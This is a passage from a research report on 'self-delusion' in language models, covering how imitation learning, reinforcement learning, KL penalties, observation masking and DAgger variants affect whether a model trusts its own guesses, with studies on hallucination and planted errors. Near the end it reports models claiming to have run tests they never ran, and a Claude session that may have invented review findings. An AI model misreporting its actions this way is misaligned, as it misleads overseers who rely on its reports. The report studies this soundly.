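John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead developer of ChatGPT, made a related argument in an April 2023 public lecture, described in Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to The Decoder, he compared a pretrained model to a network of stored facts, which fine-tuning on example answers teaches it to use. Suppose an example asks for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film and answers "Solo". This teaches the model to retrieve the title if it has stored that fact, but to produce a title anyway if it hasn't. The people who write the examples can't prevent this by checking their facts, because the harm comes from correct answers that the model hadn't stored.

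Examples can also teach a model how to express uncertainty, but not when, because that depends on what the model has learned. Schulman proposed using reinforcement learning to teach it when. Goldberg explains why in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). Some made-up answers will be right by luck, but most will be wrong, so in the long run the model scores better by using what it has learned or declining to answer. Goldberg adds that a model that never outputs "I don't know" can't earn a reward for it, so it may first need some training by imitation.

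Schulman's argument has the same starting point as the theory of self-delusion, a demonstrator who knows more than the learner, but it mostly concerns an earlier step. In the "Maxwell" example, it concerns the guess itself, whereas self-delusion begins when the model treats the guess as evidence. Counterfactual teaching leaves the guessing in place, but reinforcement learning could remove it, and a model that has written no guess has nothing to be misled by. It could still misread its own words whenever it did guess. (Schulman also listed a kind of error in which a model continues a mistake it made earlier, which is closer to self-delusion.)

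The evidence for Schulman's claim about imitation is mixed. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly during fine-tuning, and that their tendency to state falsehoods rises linearly as they learn them. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model's wrong answers tend to resemble the answers its fine-tuning data gave to unfamiliar questions. This fits Schulman's account well, since changing those answers to "I don't know" changes what the model says when it lacks knowledge.

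Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested a rival explanation, that new facts interfere with stored ones. They taught models up to a million invented facts that placed fictional locations in real countries. Some locations had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. If the harm came from learning to answer without knowledge, the type of name shouldn't matter. But with a million realistic names, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points, while with codes it never fell by more than four. They conclude that new facts mainly interfere with similar ones. However, they counted only questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning, so their result explains forgetting but doesn't settle why models guess on questions they never could answer, which is the subject of Schulman's argument.

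A commenter on Goldberg's post objected, citing OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. In that paper, models trained only on examples made things up less often than models that also had reinforcement learning. Another commenter replied that this was true only of the largest model, and by a small margin.

### Who chose the actions

The first premise holds when the model trains on answers it has just written. It can fail in off-policy preference training, which uses stored answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, trains a model to favour the better answer in each recorded pair. The effect on self-delusion depends on who wrote the answers. If a person looked up the paper's author before writing the preferred answer, the words after the name follow an informed statement. Training on that answer teaches the model to treat such statements as reliable, as behavioural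 cloning does.

If an earlier version of the model wrote both answers, nobody who knew θ chose the words, and the preference can still favour the more accurate answer. Off-policy data therefore do not always cause delusion. But they contain few of the situations that the current model's own outputs lead to, which are where its delusions need correcting.

Reinforcement learning also rarely starts from scratch. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a search agent that first had to imitate examples because its attempts were otherwise too malformed to grade. Reinforcement learning then has to undo any delusions the model learned from the examples.

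### What produces the outcomes

An agent that uses a search tool or a computer terminal receives a real result after each action, but a model that answers a question in a single turn receives nothing until it has finished. If it names Maxwell in its first sentence, it writes the second without any new information. It then receives a single score for the whole answer, which doesn't show which sentence was wrong.

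The hidden information θ may also stay the same across attempts. GRPO compares the scores of several attempts at the same question, and these attempts all share one θ. Unless the model trains on many different questions, it may just learn who wrote one particular paper.

Human raters may not know the truth either. Schulman pointed out that they often lack the information to check a statement, so their approval reflects "what's convincing, what sounds right". OpenAI's reward model at the time also learned only which of two answers raters preferred, not how much better it was. An answer that confidently describes Maxwell's career may well sound more convincing than one that questions the name, in which case reinforcement learning would reward the delusion. A reward model can also make factual errors. Kang and colleagues found that these errors can significantly undermine reinforcement learning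 for factual accuracy, and that controlling how the reward model errs reduces the damage.

Some developers replace the world with a simulator. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) lists several methods, including Dreamer and DreamGym, that train agents on imagined rollouts. Whether this helps against self-delusion depends on what the simulator learned from. Suppose a sequence model learns the bandit from the demonstrator's recordings and is then used to simulate the machine. After a failed pull of arm 3, a second pull of that arm pays out 62.5% of the time in the simulation, and a pull of any other arm 52.3% of the time, because those are the frequencies for an informed demonstrator. A learner that maximised reward in this simulator would return to arm 3 every time. Reinforcement learning would then make the delusion worse, even though the learner chose all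 its own actions.

### Beliefs that the reward doesn't reach

Reward can correct a false belief only if the belief changes what the model does and that change lowers its reward. Neither is true in the prize-or-frog problem. A learner that has no information about where the prize is wins half the time with either box, so on average training doesn't change the policy, and the model continues to predict a prize in every box it opens.

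Training the model directly on the outcomes would correct this, but standard methods don't do so. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes the usual practice of computing the loss only on tokens the model wrote and masking the observations. It explains that the model didn't produce the observations, and that including them in the loss makes training unstable when the environment returns unexpected text. The model still reads the outcomes and uses them to choose later actions, but it isn't trained to predict them. Its outcome predictions can therefore change only as a side effect of changes to its actions.

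This side effect can be weak or even harmful. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 50,000 recorded terminal sessions, with the loss on the actions only. At first, the parameter changes that would improve action predictions were similar to those that would improve predictions of the terminal's output, with a cosine similarity of 0.83. After 10 to 20 of the 781 training steps, their similarity had fallen almost to zero. By the end, the model predicted the output worse than it had before fine-tuning. This was imitation learning, not reinforcement learning, but standard GRPO also leaves the observations out of the loss.

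*ECHO* (2026) supplies the missing signal with a simple change to the loss, adding ordinary next-token prediction on the observations in the model's own rollouts. This amounts to factual teaching during reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues also propose removing the mask during the earlier imitation stage. When θ is hidden, that would teach the deluded predictions, because a demonstrator rather than the model chose the actions in those recordings.

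*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar method, PaW. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PaW raised success from 70.0% under GRPO alone to 77.9% on ALFWorld's household tasks, and from 60.6% to 68.6% on WebShop's shopping tasks. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were three to four points. ECHO had less consistent results when Zhang and colleagues tested it on terminal tasks. Starting from models trained only on actions, it scored 5.9% on single attempts with 4 billion parameters, compared with 5.6% for GRPO, but 9.6% with 8 billion, compared with 12.3% for GRPO. These figures measure task success, so they don't show whether the models' beliefs about outcomes became more accurate.

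PaW's loss, unlike ECHO's, is also unsuited to learning exact probabilities. To limit the influence of unpredictable text, Lu and colleagues replaced the usual penalty of −log p with 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the real token, and ignored tokens whose p was already above a cut-off. When there are two possible outcomes, the average of 1 − p is lowest when the model gives all the probability to the more likely one. With the cut-off, the prediction instead settles near that value, whatever the true frequency is. In the bandit, a model trained this way would learn that arm 3 will probably fail again, but not that it has a 28.8% chance of paying.

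### When a guess costs nothing

Schulman's proposal depends on a reward that scores a wrong answer lower than no answer, and many rewards don't. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two rewards. The first gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The second is the same except that it gives 0 for declining to answer. A guess with a one in ten chance of being right scores −0.8 on average under either reward. Declining scores −1 under the first reward, so the model should always guess. Under the second, it should guess only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

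They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on four sets of factual questions, without access to documents:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Imitation of correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, declining earns −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, declining earns 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

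The second row supports Schulman's claim about imitation. The last two rows support his claim about reinforcement learning, but only for a suitable reward. With the first reward, the model made more false statements than before training, because it no longer declined to answer any questions.

According to *KARL* (2026), the second reward can also lead a model to decline far too often. When every response to a question is either wrong or a refusal, the refusals always have the advantage, so the model may stop trying to answer hard questions.

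### A different target, and a tie to the old model

Even if all three premises hold, reinforcement learning doesn't lead to the interventional policy. After one failed pull of arm 3, that policy still returns to it 13.8% of the time, whereas a learner that maximises reward never does so on the last pull. For most purposes, the reward-maximising behaviour is better.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximising reward alone makes a language model produce only its highest-scoring texts and lose its variety. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, π0, so that training maximises

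E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π0).

Here r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective is

π*(a) ∝ π0(a) · exp(r(a)/β).

The proof rewrites the objective as −β · KL(π ‖ π*) plus a constant, which is largest when π equals π*. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as a Bayesian update, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Any delusion in the pretrained model is then part of the prior, and the reward has to outweigh it.

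*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for an agent's whole trajectory. Applied to trajectories, the formula also makes lucky outcomes more likely, which no policy can do in a random environment. This problem doesn't arise for a single last pull, because r(a) can be the average reward of arm a.

The following calculation is this report's own. After arm 3 has failed once, π0 gives it a probability of 0.267 and gives each other arm 0.183. The expected rewards are 0.288 and 0.365. The formula then gives these probabilities for the last pull:

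| β | Arm 3 | Each other arm |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.267 | 0.183 |
| 1 | 0.252 | 0.187 |
| 0.5 | 0.238 | 0.191 |
| 0.205 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.144 | 0.214 |
| 0.05 | 0.072 | 0.232 |

The tuned model still prefers the failed arm whenever β is greater than

(0.365 − 0.288) / ln(0.267 / 0.183) ≈ 0.205.

This threshold applies to rewards of 0 and 1. GRPO rescales its rewards, which would change the threshold but not the pattern. If π0 were the interventional policy instead, arm 3 would be the least likely choice at every value of β.

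The penalty preserves strong delusions more than weak ones. After five failed pulls of arm 3, π0 gives that arm a probability of 0.54, and the threshold falls to about 0.079. With β = 0.1, the tuned model therefore pulls arm 3 again 14.4% of the time after one failure, but 25.6% after five. No single β reproduces the interventional policy, because matching it takes a β of about 0.094 after one failure and 0.052 after five.

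A model trained without the penalty may still stay close to π0. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that, in practice, an explicit penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training once the model reaches a certain KL divergence from its starting point. In the bandit, the divergence needed to remove the model's preference for arm 3 is 0.012 (in natural-log units) after one failure and 0.25 after five. Stopping early may therefore correct the weaker delusion, after one failure, but not the stronger one, after five.

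## What do experiments on language models show?

A direct test of self-delusion in a language model would need training data from an informed demonstrator, a choice that the model makes without the demonstrator's information, and a measurement of the model's beliefs afterwards. Researchers could then repeat the test after reinforcement learning. The experiments in this section are less direct. They put repeated actions or mistakes into a model's record and observe what the model does next. Only the bandit experiments involve hidden information, which is how much reward each arm tends to give, and no demonstrator has that information either. In the other experiments, the model has all the information it needs to answer correctly, so they can show behavior that resembles self-delusion but not the cause of self-delusion.

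### Returning to a bad arm

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave bandit problems to Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The prompt describes a room with coloured buttons, lists the choices and rewards so far, and asks for the next choice. Each game lasts 50 choices.

Researchers tested how strongly models tend to repeat past actions. They wrote short histories of random choices among ten arms, repeated the last choice up to 100 times, and recorded the probability the model gave each arm. They called a choice "frequent" if it was the most common arm in the history and some other arm had given better rewards. The smallest model made the frequent choice 96% of the time, and the largest made it 14% of the time.

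They then trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning. The models wrote out their reasoning, chose an arm and received a reward from the machine. A pool of 512 different bandits kept them from memorising which arm was best. For histories with up to ten repeats, the 2-billion-parameter model changed like this:

| Choice | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The most frequent arm, though another had paid better | 70% | 35% |
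| The best-paying arm so far | 22% | 30% |
| Any other arm | 8% | 35% |

A player who chose at random would pick the frequent arm about 10% of the time, so much of the bias remained. The bias also stayed high in histories with many repeats. This fits the calculation that a penalty for moving away from the original model, which Schmied and colleagues used, preserves strong delusions more than weak ones. But a game of 50 pulls can't contain 90 repeats of one arm, so the training never covered the longest histories, which would be enough to explain the result.

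Regret, the reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm, fell in both trained models. The smaller model also explored more, trying 52% of the ten arms in an average game, up from 40% before training. Reasoning accounts for a good part of the improvement, since the same model trained without reasoning barely matched the untrained model with it. The fall in frequent choices is harder to explain by reasoning, because the test apparently measured the action probabilities directly, with no new reasoning before them.

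It is less clear that the original bias was self-delusion. The model may just have been continuing a repetitive text as such texts usually continue, without any belief about the arm. Measuring the reward the model predicts from the arm could help distinguish these explanations, but the test measured only choices.

A language model's choices can be a poor guide to its beliefs. In one experiment, the largest model was asked to follow UCB, an algorithm that scores each arm by its average reward plus a bonus for arms it has rarely tried. The model identified the highest-scoring arm in 87% of its written calculations. When it did, it chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the highest-scoring arm among those it had already tried.

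When Schmied and colleagues trained the small model to imitate 32,000 recorded games played by UCB, its regret came close to UCB's, with or without written reasoning. The theory predicts this for recordings of a learning algorithm such as UCB, which starts with no information about which arm is best. Reinforcement learning also led to good play on this task, but imitation worked better.

### Errors in a running total

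*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used a task that needs no exploration. The model receives a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the user gives one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and reports the result. Most of the models could do a single step almost perfectly but got worse over many turns. By turn 15, even Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters had made an error in more than half of its runs.

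Long conversations are also hard for other reasons, so the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with either all correct totals or a mix with a chosen share of wrong ones. They then tested the model at turn 100, scoring only whether it added the new number correctly to the previous total, so carrying an old error forward did not count against it.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models were more accurate over long histories, and the largest, with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect when the history was correct. But errors in the history still made them less accurate. The researchers suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from examples in its prompt, which is stronger in larger models.

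The task has no hidden information, since the prompt contains all the words and their numbers. The result can still be read as self-delusion if θ is the writer's skill. In human text, a column of wrong sums is evidence of a careless writer, who will probably get the next sum wrong too. A model that infers carelessness from its own turns and then writes as a careless person would makes the inference come true, much like the bandit learner that latches onto an arm. Sinha and colleagues similarly describe a drift "toward a personality that makes errors", but their experiment can't distinguish this inference from plain copying of a pattern.

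Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, later tested how a model responds to a single planted error. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters processed a long list of records, numbering each one and doing a small sum for it. Without interference, the model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. After about 100 steps, Serval added 10 to one of the numbers the model had recorded. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it in all 20 runs, usually at the next step.

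Under the scoring rule of Sinha and colleagues, these runs contain no further errors, because the model kept adding one correctly. The model relied on its own record as long as nothing contradicted it, which is sensible after a hundred correct entries. A deluded bandit learner, by contrast, keeps its belief despite contrary evidence. However, the reminder was unusually strong evidence because it stated the answer.

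### When the model reasons first

Sinha and colleagues found that planted errors stopped affecting Qwen3's accuracy once its reasoning mode was turned on. Accuracy at turn 100 was the same whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong.

There are two proposed explanations for this effect. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the task right instead of continuing the preceding text. Or the effect may come from how chat software handles reasoning. The software deletes Qwen3's earlier reasoning from the conversation after each turn, so the model starts afresh on each new turn, and its reasoning hardly refers to its earlier answers.

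Step-by-step reasoning alone doesn't seem to make models resist errors, since planted errors still lowered the accuracy of ordinary models that were asked to reason this way. However, these models differed from the ones that resisted errors both in their training and in what they could see of their past. Their earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation, and when it was deleted, they stopped reasoning altogether. Cutting the history also has a clear effect by itself, since an ordinary Gemma 3 model kept the total correct for longer when it saw only the most recent turns.

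Qwen3's training was also more complicated than the first explanation assumes. Alibaba used reinforcement learning on the two flagship models, which have 32 and 235 billion parameters. It trained the smaller models mainly by distillation, which means teaching a model to match a stronger one. In part of the distillation, the small model wrote the text and the flagship's probabilities served as labels. This is close to labelling the learner's own trajectories, except that the teacher had no extra information. Of the four sizes that Sinha and colleagues used (4, 8, 14 and 32 billion), only the largest was trained directly with reinforcement learning.

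### The same error in two places

If a model treats its own words as evidence, it should rely on a statement more when the statement appears in its own turn. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error either at the start of the model's answer or in the user's message. Some errors were trivial, such as 1 + 1 = 3, some were planted in solutions to school mathematics problems, and some came from real solutions by language models. The score was how often the model still reached the right answer.

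| Average of 14 models without reasoning | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's answer | Model's answer, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Real faulty solutions | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui defines a model's blind spot as the share of its accuracy that it loses when the error is in its own answer instead of the user's message. A model that scores 80% when the error is in the user's message and 20% when it is in its own answer has a blind spot of 75%. The average over the 14 models was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. The models were therefore able to correct most of these errors but didn't do so without the added word.

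Tsui also traced part of this behaviour to the internal activity of two models. He averaged the difference in activity between the two placements and subtracted it while the model was processing its own error. This raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. The turn markers therefore make these models rely more on their own words, as one would expect if informed people wrote most of the assistant turns in the training data.

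A more ordinary explanation is that the model fails to object out of conversational habit, not because it believes the error. A wrong answer in a user's message invites a reply, but a model that has just written "The answer is 3" has finished its turn and may stop there. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

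The 64.5% also applies only to planted errors. Tsui collected mistakes that three small models had made themselves and failed to correct, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these mistakes. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest, in which case moving them to a user's message would not have helped.

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of code, documentation and scripts containing 150 planted errors, either in the session that had produced them or in a new one. The model found 28.3% of the errors when it reviewed in the original session and 27.1% when it reviewed in a new one, and the overall difference in review quality was not significant (p = 0.26). This suggests that the blind spot matters less when somebody asks the model to check. It doesn't contradict Tsui's result,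 because a request to review the text may have the same effect as "Wait".

### Training, or the habit of checking?

Models that reason before answering had almost no blind spot in Tsui's tests. Reinforcement learning is one candidate explanation, but the Qwen3 results make it hard to accept as the whole one. This table shows how often the models reached the right answer with an error in their own text, averaged over the three sets:

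| Qwen3 model | Main training method | Reasoning off | Reasoning off, plus "Wait" | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | distillation | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| 30 billion | distillation | 10.4% | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| 32 billion | reinforcement learning | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| 235 billion | reinforcement learning | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

Each row is one set of weights, used in different ways. If reinforcement learning had made the model rely less on its own words in general, the effect should also appear with reasoning off. But the 32-billion-parameter model, which had the reinforcement learning, did worst of all in that condition. The training may have changed only how the model behaves while reasoning, the benefit may come from the reasoning itself, or a later stage of training may have undone some of the effect. Tsui notes that Alibaba fine-tuned the models again after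 reinforcement learning to combine the reasoning and non-reasoning modes in one model.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the content of the training data. He counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in several public datasets. The typical example contained none in the datasets for ordinary chat models, but 30 and 170 in two datasets of text written by reasoning models. He then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 5,306 examples of such reasoning, and the blind spot shrank by 76%. DeepSeek had trained two other Llama models to imitate its reasoning model R1, without applying reinforcement learning to them, and they showed a reduction of 84%.

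R1 did not know the answers to the problems it worked on, which weakens this objection to the causal theory. When it wrote a wrong intermediate result, the recording contains the mistake and often the correction. Such recordings therefore show a student model how often an uninformed writer's statements turn out to be wrong. Reinforcement learning may still have been necessary to produce a demonstrator that corrects itself.

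*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested whether correction examples help with a model's real mistakes. The researchers took correct solutions to multiplication problems and small Sudoku puzzles, planted errors in a fifth of them, and followed each error with an admission and the right step. They trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on these solutions. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model on correct solutions only and collected the errors those copies made.

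On Sudoku, the trained Qwen2.5 model recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of its twin's errors. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of planted errors and 20% of its twin's. Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of its twin's multiplication errors, but it corrected only 40% and repeated the original mistake in a quarter of cases.

The planted errors were fairly realistic. For multiplication, more than 95% of the twins' errors also appeared, digit for digit, among 10,000 samples from the error-planting program. Wu and colleagues conclude that models make errors in particular contexts where they favor the wrong step, and that training on randomly placed errors doesn't prepare them for those errors. This agrees with Tsui's small figures for natural errors. It also limits what his fine-tuning result can show, since he tested the fine-tuned model on errors it hadn't made.

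Wu and colleagues say their result helps explain why reinforcement learning works, since it trains a model on its own mistakes. That is plausible and fits the theory, but their experiment used supervised training, so it supports the explanation only indirectly. Two other studies suggest that the benefit is not automatic. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used GRPO to train models that reasoned poorly in Korean, then gave them their own wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The models had not learned to correct themselves in Korean. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model only to produce solutions hardly improved its ability to check them, and sometimes made it worse. Training the model explicitly to check its solutions did help, even with small models.

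### Reasoning models that follow wrong drafts

The strongest evidence against a general cure comes from Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*. They gave 11 reasoning models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, along with one or two wrong solutions to each problem, and instructed the models to check each solution before writing their own. They chose problems that strong open models solved only some of the time.

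Most open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on the mathematics contests, and more on some other tasks. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters solved 78.5% of the puzzles without a draft, 43.4% with one wrong draft and 25.5% with two. The commercial models, which the researchers tested only on contest problems, lost much less. GPT-5 lost at most 6.3 points and Gemini 3 Pro at most 3.9.

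Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy, which stayed well below normal on most tasks. Their new solutions to the Game of 24 still resembled the draft in structure more than solutions written from scratch did. Some models recovered when they had recognised the error themselves, but gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, still performed much worse than normal.

The drafts were in the user's prompt and mostly came from other models, so this isn't self-delusion in the strict sense. In another test, gpt-oss-20b repeatedly revised its own previous answer. Its accuracy fell from round to round, while taking a majority vote over independent attempts increased it.

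This seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' finding that Qwen3 ignored earlier errors when it reasoned. The results may differ because of what the models could read. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, the record of earlier turns contained only numbers because the software had removed the reasoning. Cheng and colleagues showed the models whole solutions, whose steps could lead a model to the same mistake. If so, deleting old reasoning explains more of Qwen3's resistance to errors than reinforcement learning does.

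A model can have a small blind spot and still be bad at resisting errors. One of the R1 imitators, with 8 billion parameters, reached the right answer 48.9% of the time when a real faulty solution was in its own text and 49.1% when it was in the user's message. Its blind spot is close to zero by Tsui's measure, but it failed about half the time in both cases. In the Game of 24, a wrong draft in the prompt cut the same model's success rate from 35.3% to 5.4%.

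A model can also follow reasoning text too readily. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b in a small maze where it could see the whole map. When they cut off its reasoning and inserted reasoning from a different decision, its next move tended to follow the inserted text. In a few ordinary runs, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly said, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. The model saw no record of its earlier moves, so it had no past actions to misread. The experiment does show that a change in a model's actions need not come from a change in its beliefs about the world.

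### Reports of actions that never happened

A model can also write that it has done something it hasn't, such as running a test, and then rely on the nonexistent result. This is the same kind of mistake as relying on an author's name it guessed. Reinforcement learning could reduce such claims or encourage them, depending on whether the grader checks that the test was run or only reads the report.

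Studies of how training affects false statements in general have conflicting results, so they give no clear prediction. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one study in which supervised training followed by reinforcement learning reduced false statements, while either stage alone tended to increase them. In another, reinforcement learning often increased them even after supervised training. Several studies found that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to decline a question, even when it has no answer.

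In Song's experiment, a session of Claude may have invented an action. It was supposed to start the separate reviews and save their findings. For one of the three runs in the original session, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that created the result files. The session may have written these findings itself, but the text would also have matched if it had copied genuine findings into the script. Song couldn't tell which happened and excluded the run. With that run included, reviewing in a new session had seemed significantly better than reviewing in the old one (p = 0.043).

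## What do these procedures cost?

The experiments on language models give little reason to expect ordinary reinforcement learning to remove self-delusion reliably, so a designer who wants it gone may have to pay for the correction. The procedures differ in what they use up:

| Procedure | Work for the demonstrator | Who must know θ during training | Environment steps | Compute | Risk from running a faulty policy |
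|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Recordings | Only the demonstrator, when recording | None | One supervised training run | None until the model is in use |
| Counterfactual teaching, DAgger | A label at every step the learner takes | The demonstrator | All of the learner's rollouts | Rollouts and repeated training | Yes |
| Training on the outcomes of the model's own rollouts | None beyond any recordings | Nobody | Rollouts, each with a new θ | A short extra training stage | Yes |
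| Inferring θ from effects | Recordings long enough to reveal θ | Only the demonstrator, when recording | Exploration, each time with a new θ | Three networks | Yes, while exploring |
| Self-distillation | A written solution or feedback for each problem | The informed copy of the model | None for single answers | One short rollout and the teacher's scoring | Little, if the output is only text |
| Reinforcement learning | None, but each attempt needs a reward | Nobody, though the grader must judge results | Many rollouts per task | Usually the highest | Yes, over many attempts |

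The procedure in the third row requires the fewest resources, but in the padlock experiment of Douglas and colleagues it corrected the model's predictions and hardly improved its play. Improving the model's choices requires labels or rewards. Labels cost almost nothing in a simulator, because a program can read θ and name the right action. They become expensive when the demonstrator is a person or a large model billed by the word.

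### Why labels are expensive

To make a recording, the demonstrator performs the task once, whereas labelling requires a decision for every step of every rollout. In the running task described earlier, DAgger collected nine batches of 20 or 25 trajectories, each up to 1,000 steps long, or up to 225,000 labels in total. A program supplied these labels, but a person naming one action per second would need more than 60 hours to supply 225,000.

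The learner also changes after each round of training and gets into new situations, so the demonstrator has to come back to label them. The old labels stay correct, but they may not cover the histories that the new learner produces. A competent demonstrator would never have entered many of these situations and has no practice in handling them.

People also give worse labels when they are not in control. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains that drivers steer by feeling how the car responds. If the learner is driving and the person only names the right steering angle, the person doesn't get that feedback. If control switches between them at random, as in the early rounds of DAgger, the car seems to respond late, and people tend to overcorrect. In the paper's driving simulator, DAgger's results became unstable in later rounds, when the learner had control more often. Kelly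 and colleagues suspect that the labels had got worse, though they did not measure label quality directly.

### Asking less often

In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the learner drives until a person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. Only the person's actions during these recoveries become training labels.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated obstacles, with a safety driver on board. All methods started from 10,000 recorded actions. Over about a kilometre of test driving each, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision, DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision, and HG-DAgger's had no failures of either kind. A kilometre is too short to rank DAgger and HG-DAgger. HG-DAgger saves few labels. It collected 2,000 per round like the others until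 the last round, when it collected fewer because the learner seldom needed a person to take over. It improves the conditions under which people give labels, but somebody has to watch the car all the time.

Other variants let the robot decide when to call for help. SafeDAgger does so when it predicts that the person would act differently from the robot. LazyDAgger uses a similar test but leaves the person in control for longer, so that control switches between them less often. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) added two other triggers: the robot calls for help when several copies of its policy output different actions, or when it estimates a high risk of failing the task. The designer sets how often the robot may call, such as on 1% of steps, and the program adjusts the thresholds to match.

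They compared the methods on a simulated robot arm that threads a ring over a peg. The training figures are averages over successful episodes:

| Method | Calls for the human per episode | Human actions per episode | Share of steps under human control | Success afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 18% | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 11% | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 17% | 57% |
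| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 42% | 73% |

Plain DAgger would need a label on 100% of steps. Cloning from a similar amount of extra demonstration succeeded 24% of the time.

Which method is cheapest depends on the price of an interruption. Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as

burden = C · (L + I),

where C is the number of interruptions per episode, L is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and I is the number of actions per intervention. On the figures in the table, ThriftyDAgger is a smaller burden than LazyDAgger only if each switch wastes as much time as about 52 actions. That may be realistic for somebody with other work to do. In a study with ten people who each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game, ThriftyDAgger needed about 20 human actions per completed task, against 43 for LazyDAgger. HG-DAgger needed 39, and its users had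 no time for the game.

None of these experiments hid information from the robot in a way that would produce self-delusion, so it is doubtful that the savings would carry over to settings where this happens. Copies of a policy trained on the same recordings share the same delusion. In the five-armed bandit, each copy would return to arm 3 with a probability of about 0.54 after five failures. Because the copies would agree, the robot would not call for help. A risk estimate trained on the robot's own failures is more likely to catch the problem.

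Letting the demonstrator choose when to step in creates a different bias, because that choice depends on θ. Suppose the demonstrator takes over only after the learner has pulled a wrong arm. All the labels then come from episodes in which the last arm was wrong, so the demonstrator names that arm only 10% of the time. The rate is the same even when the arm has just produced a reward, where the correct rate is 31%. The learner would therefore learn to choose rewarded arms too rarely.

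The proof for counterfactual teaching suggests a safer way to use fewer labels. The best prediction for a history is the same however often that history is labeled, as long as the decision to label it does not depend on θ. A designer could therefore request labels at a random tenth of the steps, or at steps chosen using only the visible history, and training would still move the learner toward the interventional policy.

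### Stronger models as teachers

For language agents, the demonstrator is usually a larger model, and the cost depends on how much text it reads and writes. Three studies have adapted DAgger to this case.

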